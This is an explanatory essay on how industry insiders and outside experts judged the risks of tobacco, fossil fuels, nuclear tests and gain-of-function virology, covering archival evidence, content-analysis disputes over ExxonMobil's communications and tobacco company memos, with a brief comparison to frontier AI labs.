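# How scientists in tobacco, fossil fuel, nuclear and virology research judged the risks of their own work, and what this suggests about AI labs

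## Four cases of scientists judging the risks of their own work

Scientists sometimes have to judge the dangers of their own research or of the products their employers sell. Chemists at tobacco companies had to judge whether cigarettes cause cancer, and researchers at an oil company had to estimate how much burning oil would warm the planet. Nuclear weapons physicists had to predict how large an explosion would be and where the fallout would land. Virologists who alter influenza viruses have to judge how likely one is to escape. Scientists outside this work have judged the same dangers. Did the two groups reach different conclusions, and if so, which group judged the dangers to be greater, and why?

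An insider is a scientist who does the work that carries the risk, or who works for or receives funding from the organisation doing it. An outside expert has relevant knowledge but neither does the work nor takes money from those who do. A divergence is a difference between their judgements of the same risk. Insiders may play down a danger, but they may also see dangers that outsiders lack the data to see.

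Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are comparable to these cases because they both build the models and test them for danger. They also largely policed themselves in the United States as of late 2025, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. The comparison is imperfect, since some lab leaders publicly warn about their own product, which the cigarette makers did not do.

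### The cases

The tobacco insiders were chemists and research directors at American cigarette makers such as Philip Morris, RJ Reynolds and Lorillard, from the early 1950s on. The hazard was disease in the companies' customers, above all lung cancer. The outside experts were the epidemiologists and physicians whose studies linked smoking with cancer. The US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, drew their evidence together in a 1964 report. In 1954 the companies set up a joint committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, which gave grants to university scientists. Scientists with these grants also count as insiders, even if they never worked in a company laboratory. It is now settled that smoking causes lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema.

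At Exxon, which became ExxonMobil in 1999 after merging with Mobil, the insiders were company scientists who from the late 1970s studied how carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would change the climate. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, a 2023 review by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, found 16 temperature projections in company documents dated 1977 to 2003. Twelve came from models that the company's scientists built or ran themselves, usually with independent researchers, and the other four came from third parties. The outside experts were climate scientists in universities and government laboratories. They are not always disinterested. Supran and Oreskes, for example, have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies. The truth is largely settled because the planet has warmed enough to check the early projections, though some of them extend decades into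 the future.

The physicists who designed American hydrogen bombs worked at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense ran the tests, including the 1954 explosion in the Marshall Islands described in Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014). The designers had to predict the yield, which is the energy a device releases, expressed as an equivalent mass of TNT. They and their colleagues also had to predict the fallout. This case has fewer outside experts than the others because secrecy kept the design data from nearly everyone without a clearance. But the United States carried out 1,030 nuclear tests, by Brookings' count, so predictions of many weapon effects can be compared with measurements. The long-term harm of fallout to health is harder to determine.

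Gain-of-function research covers any experiment that gives a biological agent new or enhanced properties, but the dispute concerns only experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. The insiders are virologists such as Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who both altered avian influenza viruses. Universities and research institutes employ them, and the US National Institutes of Health has paid for much of the work. The fear is that an infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic, or that someone could misuse the published methods. Many of the outside experts are epidemiologists, such as Lipsitch and Galvani, who argued in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) for safer ways of learning the same things. That summer, a group of critics met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and called for a risk-benefit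 assessment of the experiments, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*. Defenders of the research responded with their own statement, under the name Scientists for Science, and hundreds of scientists signed each. In July 2026 the US government announced an end to federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, to take effect in mid-November, and the American Society for Microbiology objected at once, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The ban only restricts what agencies may fund, and nobody has settled which side was right about the risk.

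### Candour, disagreement and accuracy

People who ask whether the scientists got the risk right may have any of three comparisons in mind, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

One comparison is between private belief, which is what a person thinks the risk is, and stated belief, which is what the person or the organisation says in public. Internal papers, anonymous answers and conduct can reveal private belief. The comparison tests candour, and it depends on documents whose writers did not expect outsiders to read them, such as the company archives that lawsuits and journalists have opened. The private and public evidence must come from the same years, because an old denial and a later memo that contradicts it prove nothing about candour if the organisation really changed its mind in between. *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*, a 2023 news report, included ExxonMobil's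 reply that its understanding of climate science had developed along with that of the wider scientific community. It also matters whose belief a document records. A chemist's memo is good evidence of what the chemist thought, but much weaker evidence of what the executive who approved the advertisement thought, unless the executive read the memo and believed it.

Comparing insiders' judgments with those of outside experts can show whether the two groups disagree, but the comparison should use what the insiders privately believe. A gap between a company press release and a medical journal reflects some mixture of disagreement and lack of candour, and the comparison can't show how much of each. The two groups must also be judging the same thing, which is less common than it sounds. *Gain-of-Function Research*, a 2016 ethical analysis, reports that some estimates in the gain-of-function dispute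 give the chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year and others give it per worker per year. For a laboratory with ten workers, the first figure would be ten times the second even if everyone agreed about the risk.

Comparing predictions with outcomes tests accuracy. Agreement between insiders and outside experts can't replace this test, because both groups can be wrong. The comparison works well for quantities such as a temperature or a yield, but badly for the probability of a rare disaster. Suppose one scientist puts the chance of a laboratory-made pandemic over some period at one in ten, another puts it at one in a thousand, and no such pandemic occurs. The first gave that result a 90% chance and the second 99.9%, so it barely favours the second scientist's estimate. To check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the outcomes occur, researchers need forecasts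 of many events, which a catastrophe that can happen only once can't provide.

The Exxon case is unusual because Supran and colleagues could compare the company's internal projections with its public statements, with independent projections from the same period, and with the temperatures that followed.

### Six causes of divergence

Suppose insiders and outside experts do appear to differ. There are at least six possible reasons, and they leave different traces.

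Most readers will think of concealment, in which insiders privately share the outside view while they or their employer publicly deny it. For example, a cigarette company's chemist might report carcinogens in the smoke to his director in the same year that the company tells customers nobody has proved any harm. Strictly, the experts in this situation do not disagree. Concealment is the only one of the causes that predicts accurate private papers alongside inaccurate public statements.

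Motivated belief is a sincere belief that has shifted toward what suits the believer's interest, role or identity. A tobacco executive in 1953 who sincerely expected further research to clear cigarettes would be an example. Unlike a liar, he would make the same mistake in his private letters as in his speeches. Mistakes caused by motivated belief should favour the convenient answer, most strongly where the evidence is least conclusive. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on estimating the chance of very unlikely catastrophes, describes how such mistakes can arise in technical work. There are often several models of a system, each incomplete in some known way, and a modeller who has an answer in mind while setting one up is liable to reach that answer. The paper applies this both to advocates who hope to find safety and to protesters who hope to find danger.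 Showing that someone had a motive therefore does not show that they were the one who erred.

Selection changes a group's average opinion without changing anyone's mind, because people with certain views join or leave. In 2021 Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to found Anthropic. They told CBS News that they wanted a different approach to developing safer AI. A departure like that can shift the average opinion at both companies even if all seven people's beliefs stay the same. If selection explains a difference in views, the difference should exist on the first day of employment, and each person's view should stay the same afterwards. If motivated belief explains it, views should drift after hiring. An experiment that assigns people to roles at random rules out selection, so if the people in one role still come to see less danger, the role caused the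 change.

Insiders and outside experts may also legitimately disagree because one side has better information. Insiders know their equipment and procedures, while outside experts may know how such equipment has failed elsewhere. Fouchier's argument with his critics shows how hard it is to judge from a distance which side is better informed. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk from records of laboratory infections, and Fouchier started from the same data but reached a far lower figure by arguing from the special precautions in his own laboratory. He may have known something that the general record leaves out, or he may have trusted his precautions too much. If information is the cause of a disagreement, the two sides' estimates should converge once both have the same facts, and the better-informed side should turn out to be more accurate.

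Disciplinary habits are the methods and standards of proof that people absorb in training. An epidemiologist is used to estimating one laboratory's risk from infections counted across many, while a virologist is used to asking what a particular strain can do. If these habits explain how scientists judge risk, scientists from one discipline should agree with each other whoever employs them. If motivated belief explains it, scientists from the same discipline should differ according to their kind of employer, which is called an affiliation effect. The gain-of-function dispute should be a good place to look for this effect, since most virologists have no direct stake in it. Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues (2023), in *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, describe the contested experiments as a very small fraction of all biological research,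 and Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told Undark that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do them. Virologists at other laboratories have the same training but no such experiments to defend, though they may still fear that new rules will restrict their own work.

The last cause is an omitted pathway, a route to harm that the insiders' model leaves out, which makes their estimate wrong however careful the arithmetic. Castle Bravo is the standard example. Ord and colleagues write that its designers understood the relevant physics, but their model neglected what lithium-7, one ingredient of the fuel, would do, and the bomb was far more powerful than they had predicted. If an omitted pathway is the cause, insiders' private papers should be confidently wrong, with no sign of concealment, and the error need not benefit anyone. Outside experts who borrow the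 insiders' model should repeat the mistake, so only someone who models the problem independently has much chance of catching it.

Ord and colleagues put the general problem into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A risk assessment gives the probability of X on the assumption that A is true, but what everyone wants to know is the probability of X, and

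P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In their illustration, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, which makes the overall estimate about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken. Although an unknown flaw could also mean that the danger is smaller than the report claims, they answer that almost any other value would be higher than one in a billion. A second, independent argument would reduce the problem but could not remove it. None of this shows that any particular low estimate is wrong, and the two one-in-a-thousand figures are only illustrative. In practice, the chance of catastrophe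 given a flawed argument is the harder of the two to estimate.

More than one cause can operate at once. A modeller who wants a reassuring answer may stop looking for other routes to harm once the model gives one, so motivated belief can lead to an omitted pathway. How well the causes can be separated depends on the evidence available in each case. Internal papers from the tobacco companies and Exxon can establish or rule out concealment, and the weapons programme's long series of measured results exposes omitted pathways. Gain-of-function research has so far produced neither kind of evidence on a comparable scale. Even basic data on laboratory safety are thin. Ritterson and Casagrande, whose firm had carried out the US government's own risk-benefit assessment, called for more research on laboratory safety in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017).

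## How private beliefs are reconstructed from company archives

Companies rarely choose to publish their internal documents, so most of what outsiders know about the private beliefs of tobacco and oil scientists comes from documents that employees leaked, courts forced companies to release or journalists found. The way these documents became public limits what anyone can conclude from them.

### Where the archives came from

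The tobacco archive began with a leak. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a Kentucky law firm that worked for the cigarette maker Brown and Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's papers. In 1994 someone using the name "Mr. Butts" sent about 4,000 pages to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. The company went to court to get the pages back and lost, and in 1995 the university's library put them online.

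Far more papers then came out through lawsuits that American states brought against the cigarette makers over the cost of treating sick smokers. The settlements of 1998 required the companies to make public the papers they had handed over in the litigation, an estimated 40 million pages. The San Francisco library now holds these too, in a free online collection that can be searched by full text, author, recipient, date or the serial number stamped on each page. Researchers have also used the codes that show which of the plaintiffs' requests a paper was supplied for, and they search for names and phrases from papers they have already found.

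The Exxon archive is small enough for one person to read all the known papers, which nobody could do with the tobacco collection, but only the company knows how many remain unseen. In 2015 reporters at InsideClimate News, and others at Columbia University's journalism school working with the Los Angeles Times, published internal company papers dating back to the late 1970s. ExxonMobil replied that both outlets had ignored evidence of its continuous and publicly available climate research. It also posted some of the papers on its website and challenged people to read them all. Climate Files, an archive run by the Climate Investigations Center, holds others. More papers later emerged from other companies and from the oil industry's main trade association. According to Supran and colleagues, the association had known of the danger since at least the 1950s.

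### From a document to a belief

A researcher who finds a memo still has to establish who wrote it, when, and who received it. Even when the author is known, it can be hard to tell whose beliefs the document reflects. In 1995 Mobil helped write a primer on climate science for the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group, and the primer rejected the arguments of people who denied the greenhouse effect. It is good evidence of what its authors believed, but poor evidence about the coalition's other members, who may never have read it.

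Company documents may express the writer's own view or report someone else's. A 1979 Exxon study described "the most widely held theory", that burning fossil fuels was raising carbon dioxide and would warm the planet. This summarized other people's work, and the writer could have included it without believing it. A 1982 Exxon briefing gave "our best estimate" of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which commits its writers to a view. Tobacco archives contain both kinds of statement. When a British American Tobacco scientist reported in 1958 that nearly everyone he had met on a tour of North America believed smoking caused lung cancer, he was recording their belief and not necessarily his own.

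Lawyers' drafts and executives' briefs need separate treatment because their writers had other purposes, such as preparing a statement that would hold up in court. An Exxon strategy paper from 1988 proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in climate science. This is direct evidence of what the company planned to tell people, but only indirect evidence of what the paper's author thought, since someone who sincerely found the science uncertain might have proposed the same thing.

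Once researchers know who expressed a private view and when, they compare it with what the same people, or at least the same company, said publicly at that time. A single contradiction may be a slip, so to show a pattern, researchers code many documents. They define categories of statements and apply the definitions to every document in the sample. A second person independently codes some of the same documents to check that the result doesn't depend on one reader's judgement.

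### A worked example with 187 documents

Supran and Oreskes (2017) applied this method to the Exxon papers in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. Their sample of 187 documents included 32 internal papers, which were, as far as they knew, all the relevant ones that had become public. InsideClimate News had published 28 of them. Most of the scientific publications came from a list that ExxonMobil had offered in its defence. The advertisements were paid pieces in the style of editorials ("advertorials") that Mobil and later ExxonMobil ran in The New York Times between 1989 and 2004.

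The researchers mainly checked whether each document acknowledged that global warming is real and caused by humans. They counted both explicit and implicit acknowledgement, such as a paper that assumed greenhouse gases cause warming. A document could also express doubt, express both acknowledgement and doubt, or take no position. One researcher coded every document, and both independently coded a random sample of 36. They agreed on the overall position 89% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.85.

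Doubt that was reasonable in 1980 might not be reasonable in 2000, so the study treated doubts about whether the planet was warming as reasonable in documents dated up to 1990, and doubts about whether humans were responsible as reasonable in documents dated up to 1995. Those are the years in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific panel, first reached each conclusion.

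| Type of document | Documents | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming (share of those taking a position) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Internal | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Other non-peer-reviewed | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 expressed doubt. In one from 1997, before the Kyoto climate negotiations, Mobil told readers that nobody could predict with certainty whether temperatures would rise. Supran and Oreskes concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public, but not that it had suppressed its research. They accepted the company's claim that its researchers' work had reflected the state of climate science at the time.

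The 80% figure for internal papers depends on the filter. Without it, only 17% of the internal papers that took a position simply acknowledge human-caused warming, and 61% both acknowledge and doubt it. This is because company scientists around 1980 thought more carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet, but doubted that the warming was already large enough to detect. The 1982 briefing projected that it would not be detected before 1995. The filter seems fair to people writing in 1982, since many independent scientists had the same doubts, but the 80% figure alone makes the internal papers look more emphatic than they are.

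Timing is a bigger problem, because all but two of the internal papers date from before the IPCC's 1990 report, while most of the advertorials expressing doubt came later. A private memo from 1982 can't show what anyone believed in 1997. For the later period, the study's evidence is that company scientists' journal articles contradicted the advertorials of the same years. Those articles were public, but hardly anyone outside the field read them. Half had been cited no more than 21 times, while the newspaper had millions of readers. So for the 1990s and 2000s, the study compares what the company's scientists told other scientists with what the company told everyone else. The comparison is good evidence of inconsistency, but not of what the executives believed.

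### ExxonMobil's reply and the Neuendorf review

ExxonMobil called the study inaccurate, said activists had paid for and written it, and maintained that its own statements had always been consistent with its understanding of climate science. It also said the authors had admitted that their earlier allegations of hidden research were wrong. The authors replied in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (2017) that they had never made those allegations. They also denied a financial motive, saying Oreskes had done the work as a Harvard professor without extra pay. Harvard and the Rockefeller Family Fund had supported the study. ExxonMobil later argued in *Understanding the #ExxonKnew controversy* (2021) that Rockefeller charities had financed both the 2015 journalism and a wider campaign against the company.

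The company also hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a professor of communication at Cleveland State University who specialises in content analysis, to review the study, and filed her review in a Texas court in 2018. According to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*, she found that the study lacked reliability, validity and objectivity. Her most serious objection was that the coders, who were the investigators themselves, knew what the study was meant to test, and Oreskes had tweeted two years earlier that of course Exxon had deliberately misled the public. She also objected that the sampling was inconsistent, that the study treated Exxon and Mobil as one company in years when they were separate, and that content analysis can't show how a statement affected its readers.

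Her point about separate companies matters most for comparing private with public belief. If Exxon's scientists wrote the memos and Mobil bought the advertisements, the difference between them may only show that two companies disagreed. The Daily Caller News Foundation, using a count from an industry lobbyist, reported that 25 of the 36 advertorials appeared before the 1999 merger. Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, raised the same objection in the journal that had published the study. According to InsideClimate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, he also complained that the advertorials were a tiny sample collected by Greenpeace.

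Supran and Oreskes responded to the sampling complaint in a 2020 addendum, for which they searched 1,448 advertisements and found more that took a position on climate change. With the larger sample, the share expressing doubt fell from 81% to 72% for 1989 to 2004, and it was 51% for all years together, so the contrast weakened somewhat but remained. On the merger, they showed that 12 of the 16 ExxonMobil advertorials that took a position between 2000 and 2004 still expressed doubt, which largely answers the objection for the merged company. They had less evidence for Mobil before 1999. A 1983 Mobil status report described the scientific concern about warming, and in the early 1990s the company's foundation gave Columbia University $25,000 a year for climate modelling. These records show that Mobil had access to mainstream climate science, but not that people there believed it.

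Their answer to Neuendorf herself was weaker. In the *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020), they pointed out that ExxonMobil had paid for her review, that no peer-reviewed journal had published it, and that Swarup had cited it without mentioning the payment. Neuendorf had disclosed the payment, as the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change* noted. None of this shows that she was wrong about the coders, and neither does a high agreement score, because two people with the same expectations can agree and both be biased. Research assistants filtered out irrelevant advertisements for the addendum, but the two authors still assigned the positions.

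Their better reply was that Swarup had not challenged their findings about any of the 187 documents. They had published supporting quotations for every one, so a critic could have recoded the sample and shown where the coding was biased. Their paper *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2021) also compared 180 of the company's texts by algorithm. This reduces the influence of a coder's expectations, but counting words and topics doesn't reveal whether a text affirms or doubts human-caused warming. Neuendorf was right that the study had no data on how readers reacted, so coding alone can't justify the word "misled". The study can still compare private and stated belief without knowing whether anyone was persuaded.

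### One set of messages, two readings

Even when a record is complete, dated and signed, people can still dispute what its writers believed. In March 2020 Kristian Andersen of Scripps Research in California and four other scientists published "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2" in Nature Medicine. They argued that the virus behind Covid-19 had not been deliberately engineered, and wrote that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible. In 2023 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives released their private emails and chat messages. In early February 2020, about six weeks before publication, Andersen had told his co-authors that a laboratory escape was "so friggin' likely". Another author, Andrew Rambaut, had worried about the political uproar that would follow if serious scientists accused China of even an accidental release.

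The subcommittee's Republican majority read the messages as evidence that the authors privately thought a laboratory origin likely, feared the consequences for China and for their own field, and deceptively published the opposite. The majority's strongest evidence is from April 2020, after publication, when Andersen wrote that he was still not fully convinced that laboratory culture of the virus had played no part and couldn't fully rule out engineering.

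Andersen and his co-author Robert Garry told the subcommittee that they had changed their minds as scientists are supposed to. They said they had begun with a suspicion, looked for evidence, and dropped the suspicion as they learned more, in particular that pangolin coronaviruses had a very similar version of a feature that had first looked odd to them. The record shows intermediate stages. In early February, for example, Andersen wrote that the evidence was too inconclusive for high confidence in any of the main theories. Defenders can also point out that the published paper called it impossible at that time to prove or disprove the remaining theories, so a private admission in April that one of them remained possible matched what was already public.

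The February messages fit both readings equally well, since someone who lied in March and someone who changed their mind in March would have written the same thing in February. The April messages make it hard to believe that Andersen was as confident as the paper's sentence about plausibility suggests, but "not fully convinced" is much weaker than "likely". They seem to fit an overstated conclusion better than a lie. If each author had written down a probability on the day of publication, that would have settled much of the argument, but people rarely do this when chatting with colleagues. Learning where the virus came from would not settle it either, because whether the authors were right about the origin doesn't show whether they believed what they wrote.

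### What never reaches the archive

Litigation favours damaging papers, because plaintiffs ask for documents that will help their case and their lawyers then pick out the worst. Lawyers for the state of Connecticut, for instance, compiled 116 tobacco papers under the title "Statement of Defendants' Misrepresentations", which researchers have since used as a source. The collection can prove that particular people knew particular things, but not what share of the industry's scientists agreed with them. The same caution applies to papers from lawsuits against AI companies.

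Companies' own lawyers can bias the record in the opposite direction. In 1985 a Brown and Williamson lawyer recommended clearing "deadwood" from the research files and advised that nobody make notes about it. Scientists who know that a court may read their memos also learn to write less, or to write with the court in mind. The surviving record may therefore make a company look worse or better than it was, and readers can't tell which from the documents alone.

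Counting documents also gives more weight to people who wrote more of them. Haroon Kheshgi, ExxonMobil's main climate scientist from 1986, co-authored 52 of the 72 peer-reviewed publications that Supran and Oreskes analysed. The 83% figure therefore largely reflects one man's output, and is weak evidence of how opinion was spread among his colleagues.

Many documents express no view, so they don't show what their authors believed. Twelve of the 32 internal Exxon papers stated no position on whether humans were warming the planet, perhaps because their authors took it for granted, doubted it or were writing about something else. Including documents with no position in the total lowers the share acknowledging human-caused warming from 80% to 50% for internal papers and from 12% to 8% for the original advertorials.

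## What tobacco company scientists believed about smoking

Tobacco company scientists mostly believed what outside experts believed about lung cancer at the time. The companies are often said to have known that cigarettes caused cancer long before anyone else did, and to have hidden it. Their internal papers are much stronger evidence for the second claim than for the first. However, one company's top lawyer recognized that smoking was addictive about 25 years before the US government's health experts did.

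### When outside experts became convinced

Whether a 1961 memo was ahead of outside opinion depends on when that opinion settled, and sources disagree on the date. According to *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States*, scientists considered the link between smoking and cancer proven in 1954. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), the federal judge Kessler put the consensus in 1964.

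Experts disagreed in much the same way in the 1950s. Time's *Medicine* reported in November 1953 that Cornelius Rhoads, who directed research at a New York cancer centre, called the medical question settled after a study found that tobacco tar caused cancer in mice. Two months later David Rutstein, a Harvard professor of preventive medicine, said that smokers clearly got more lung cancer but that nobody knew whether smoke caused it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Cancer Related to Smoking, Medical School Man Reports*. In June 1955 the researchers Hammond and Horn announced results from 188,000 American men. The newspaper report *Cause of Lung Cancer* put the ratio of proven lung cancer in men who smoked 40 cigarettes a day to that in non-smokers at 90 to one. That same month, *Causes of Lung Cancer* reported that W. C. Hueper, a section chief at the US National Cancer Institute, said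 he did not believe smoking was a major cause.

Official bodies then began to accept that smoking causes lung cancer. *Tobacco and the invention of quitting* quotes a US study group, formed in 1956, which concluded that excessive smoking causes the disease. Britain's Royal College of Physicians called smoking a cause in March 1962, and The Atlantic Monthly listed the British Ministry of Health, the US Public Health Service and the World Health Organization among those who had already accepted the link. The US Surgeon General's committee followed in 1964. According to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*, the tobacco industry had approved the committee's members, so its verdict was hard to dismiss as hostile. An insider who accepted the link in 1953 was therefore early, and one who still rejected it after 1964 disagreed with nearly all the experts.

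### Six documents on cancer

| Year | Writer | Conclusion | Compared with outside opinion that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Claude Teague, a chemist, for R.J. Reynolds | Clinical studies tend to confirm the link, and animal tests, though inconclusive, point to carcinogens in tobacco | Level |
| 1958 | A British American Tobacco scientist, reporting on a North American tour | All but one of the people he met believed smoking causes lung cancer | Level |
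| 1961 | Helmut Wakeham, research director, for Philip Morris's research and development committee | Smoke contains at least traces of 42 carcinogens | Level |
| 1962 | Alan Rodgman, a chemist, for R.J. Reynolds | The evidence against smoking is "overwhelming" and the evidence in its favour "scant" | Level with Britain's physicians, two years ahead of the Surgeon General |
| 1963 | Addison Yeaman, general counsel of Brown and Williamson | Research will probably find that something in smoke contributes to cancer | Level or slightly behind |
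| 1970 | The general manager for research at Gallaher, a British company, for its managing director | An experiment on dogs proves that smoke causes lung cancer | Years behind |

Teague could hardly have been ahead of the outside experts, because he was summarising 78 of their papers. But his survey shows that Reynolds was not ignorant of the evidence. From 1953 the company had on file a competent summary of the case against its product, written by a man it later made director of research and development. The 1958 report is the nearest thing to an opinion poll from the period. Its writer had met scientists inside and outside the industry and found that nearly all of them agreed, which suggests that the two groups no longer differed much in private.

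Company scientists may have known more than outside scientists about the chemistry of smoke. In 1956 Rodgman reported on his search for polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a family of compounds that includes known carcinogens, in the smoke of Reynolds's Camel cigarettes. He concluded that the company needed a way to remove nearly all of them. In 1962 he wrote that Reynolds had left much of its data unpublished because it concerned carcinogens or patentable material. A 1961 memorandum at Liggett and Myers, another cigarette maker, listed cancer-causing, cancer-promoting and poisonous materials in tobacco.

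Company scientists may also have had evidence about emphysema, a lung disease, that outsiders lacked. *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry*, by Bergman and Zill, reproduces a confidential note from December 1969 about a conversation in which a Reynolds scientist mentioned producing emphysema in rats with cigarette smoke. The Surgeon General's committee had found a relationship between smoking and emphysema but had not called it causal, so this result would have been valuable outside the company. However, the note is a second-hand account.

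The 42 carcinogens in Wakeham's 1961 memo don't by themselves show that he believed smoking caused cancer. According to Kluger's *Ashes to Ashes*, a history of the industry, Philip Morris's lawyers argued decades later that nothing in the memo showed Wakeham believed these animal carcinogens caused cancer in people. Kluger asks why, in that case, he was urging a major research programme to reduce them. Wakeham may have been responding to worried doctors and customers, whatever he himself thought. He had proposed a "medically acceptable" cigarette, and later explained that he meant one that the health community would concede posed minimal risk. But in 1963 he also warned management that the theory that compounds in smoke help other substances cause cancer would be "hard to contest", and that emphysema and bronchitis might eventually cause the industry more trouble than lung cancer. Kluger's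 reading seems the better one, though Wakeham never said outright in these papers that smoking caused cancer.

The 1970 Gallaher memo, reproduced in Frontline's *Auerbach Dog Study*, is more careful in its argument than in its summary. Gallaher's research manager was assessing an experiment in which the American pathologist Oscar Auerbach had fed smoke through tubes into the windpipes of beagles. The manager worried about the surgery, but noted that the control dogs had undergone it too and showed no cancerous or pre-cancerous changes. Practically every smoking dog became ill, whereas only about one in ten heavy smokers gets lung cancer, and he attributed this difference to the dogs' much larger dose. He concluded that smoke was certainly carcinogenic to dogs and "highly likely" to be so to humans. His summary dropped this distinction and used the memo's famous phrase, "beyond reasonable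 doubt", which The Independent's *British firm 'knew smoking caused cancer back in 1970'* quoted when the document came to light.

The memo shows how an insider handled an objection that the industry was using in public. The Tobacco Institute, the American companies' trade association, called it "impossible" to draw conclusions from dogs under such stress, according to SourceWatch's *Smoking beagles*. Gallaher's manager had considered a similar objection and found that it did not change the result. The memo doesn't show when its writer became convinced, and it can't show that Gallaher knew first, because the Royal College had published its verdict eight years earlier.

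### Nicotine and addiction

Addison Yeaman, a tobacco company lawyer, wrote in July 1963 that "nicotine is addictive" and that his company was in the business of selling it. His memo, reproduced in part in Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, quotes research comparing nicotine favourably with new tranquillisers. The Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health was more cautious. It gave a chapter of its 1964 report to the "tobacco habit" and classed smoking as a habituation, and no Surgeon General's report declared nicotine addictive until 1988. Part of this 25-year gap arose because the committee followed a definition of addiction designed for drugs that intoxicate, while Yeaman used the word in its everyday sense. Even so, he privately accepted that nicotine was addictive, which the companies went on to deny for decades.

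He was less definite about cancer than readers have assumed. Frontline's notes describe him as admitting that cigarettes cause lung cancer, but in that passage he was listing what he expected the Surgeon General's committee to say, and he added that the industry challenged those charges. Elsewhere in the memo he wrote that the odds were "greatly against" proving that smoke played no part, but this was a lawyer's estimate of his side's chances rather than an admission that smoking causes cancer.

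The same memo suggests why addiction was a legally dangerous subject for the industry. Yeaman noted that the industry had won all but one of the smokers' lawsuits that reached judgment, and that it had done so by arguing that smokers knowingly took the risk. An addicted smoker has less of a choice, so admitting addiction would have weakened that defence. When some companies conceded around 2000 that smoking was addictive, they compared nicotine to shopping or the internet, according to *Trust Us*, by the British campaign group ASH.

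### What the companies told the public

In January 1954 five manufacturers placed an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers with about 43 million readers. They said they believed their products were not harmful to health, and promised to support research and cooperate with public health officials. For the next 45 years, company spokesmen maintained that nobody had proved smoking harmful.

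In 1963, a year after Rodgman called the evidence against smoking "overwhelming", Reynolds told an elementary school teacher that medical science had been unable to establish a direct causal link between smoking and any human disease. It sent a similar letter to a school principal in 1990. In 1978 a Lorillard scientist wrote privately that the smoking habit "can never be safe", while a Tobacco Institute vice president told a magazine that smoking might or might not be hazardous. In October 1999 Philip Morris acknowledged on its website an "overwhelming" scientific consensus that smoking causes lung cancer and other diseases. But four months later, in a letter sent on its behalf to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the US stock market, the company denied that the website was an admission that cigarettes cause illness.

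Many of these statements were about proof, which made it hard to show that they were lies. When Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, told shareholders in 1962 that there was "no clinical proof" that smoking caused lung cancer, he could have defended that statement even if he accepted everything in Wakeham's memo. A Tobacco Institute memo of 1972 described the industry's strategy over nearly twenty years as creating doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it". But executives also made claims about their own beliefs, which were lies if they believed otherwise. Cullman, for example, said on television in 1971 that "we do not believe that cigarettes are hazardous".

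### What the 2006 judgment found

The US government sued the major cigarette makers in 1999 under a law against racketeering. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies in August 2006, after a trial without a jury. She looked back on the case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2016), where she counted more than 4,000 findings of fact and repeated that the evidence of an illegal enterprise had been "overwhelming".

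Kessler found that before 1964 the companies recognised internally the growing evidence that smoking causes serious disease, though outside scientists had not yet reached a consensus. She faulted the companies for falsely denying, from the 1950s onwards, a link that they acknowledged in their own documents. She did not claim that they discovered the danger first. According to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Judge Kessler's Findings*, she concluded that they still did not admit the health effects as of 2005. She also found that they had "concealed and suppressed" research data on addiction, as quoted in American Lung Association's *10 Appalling Tobacco Facts*.

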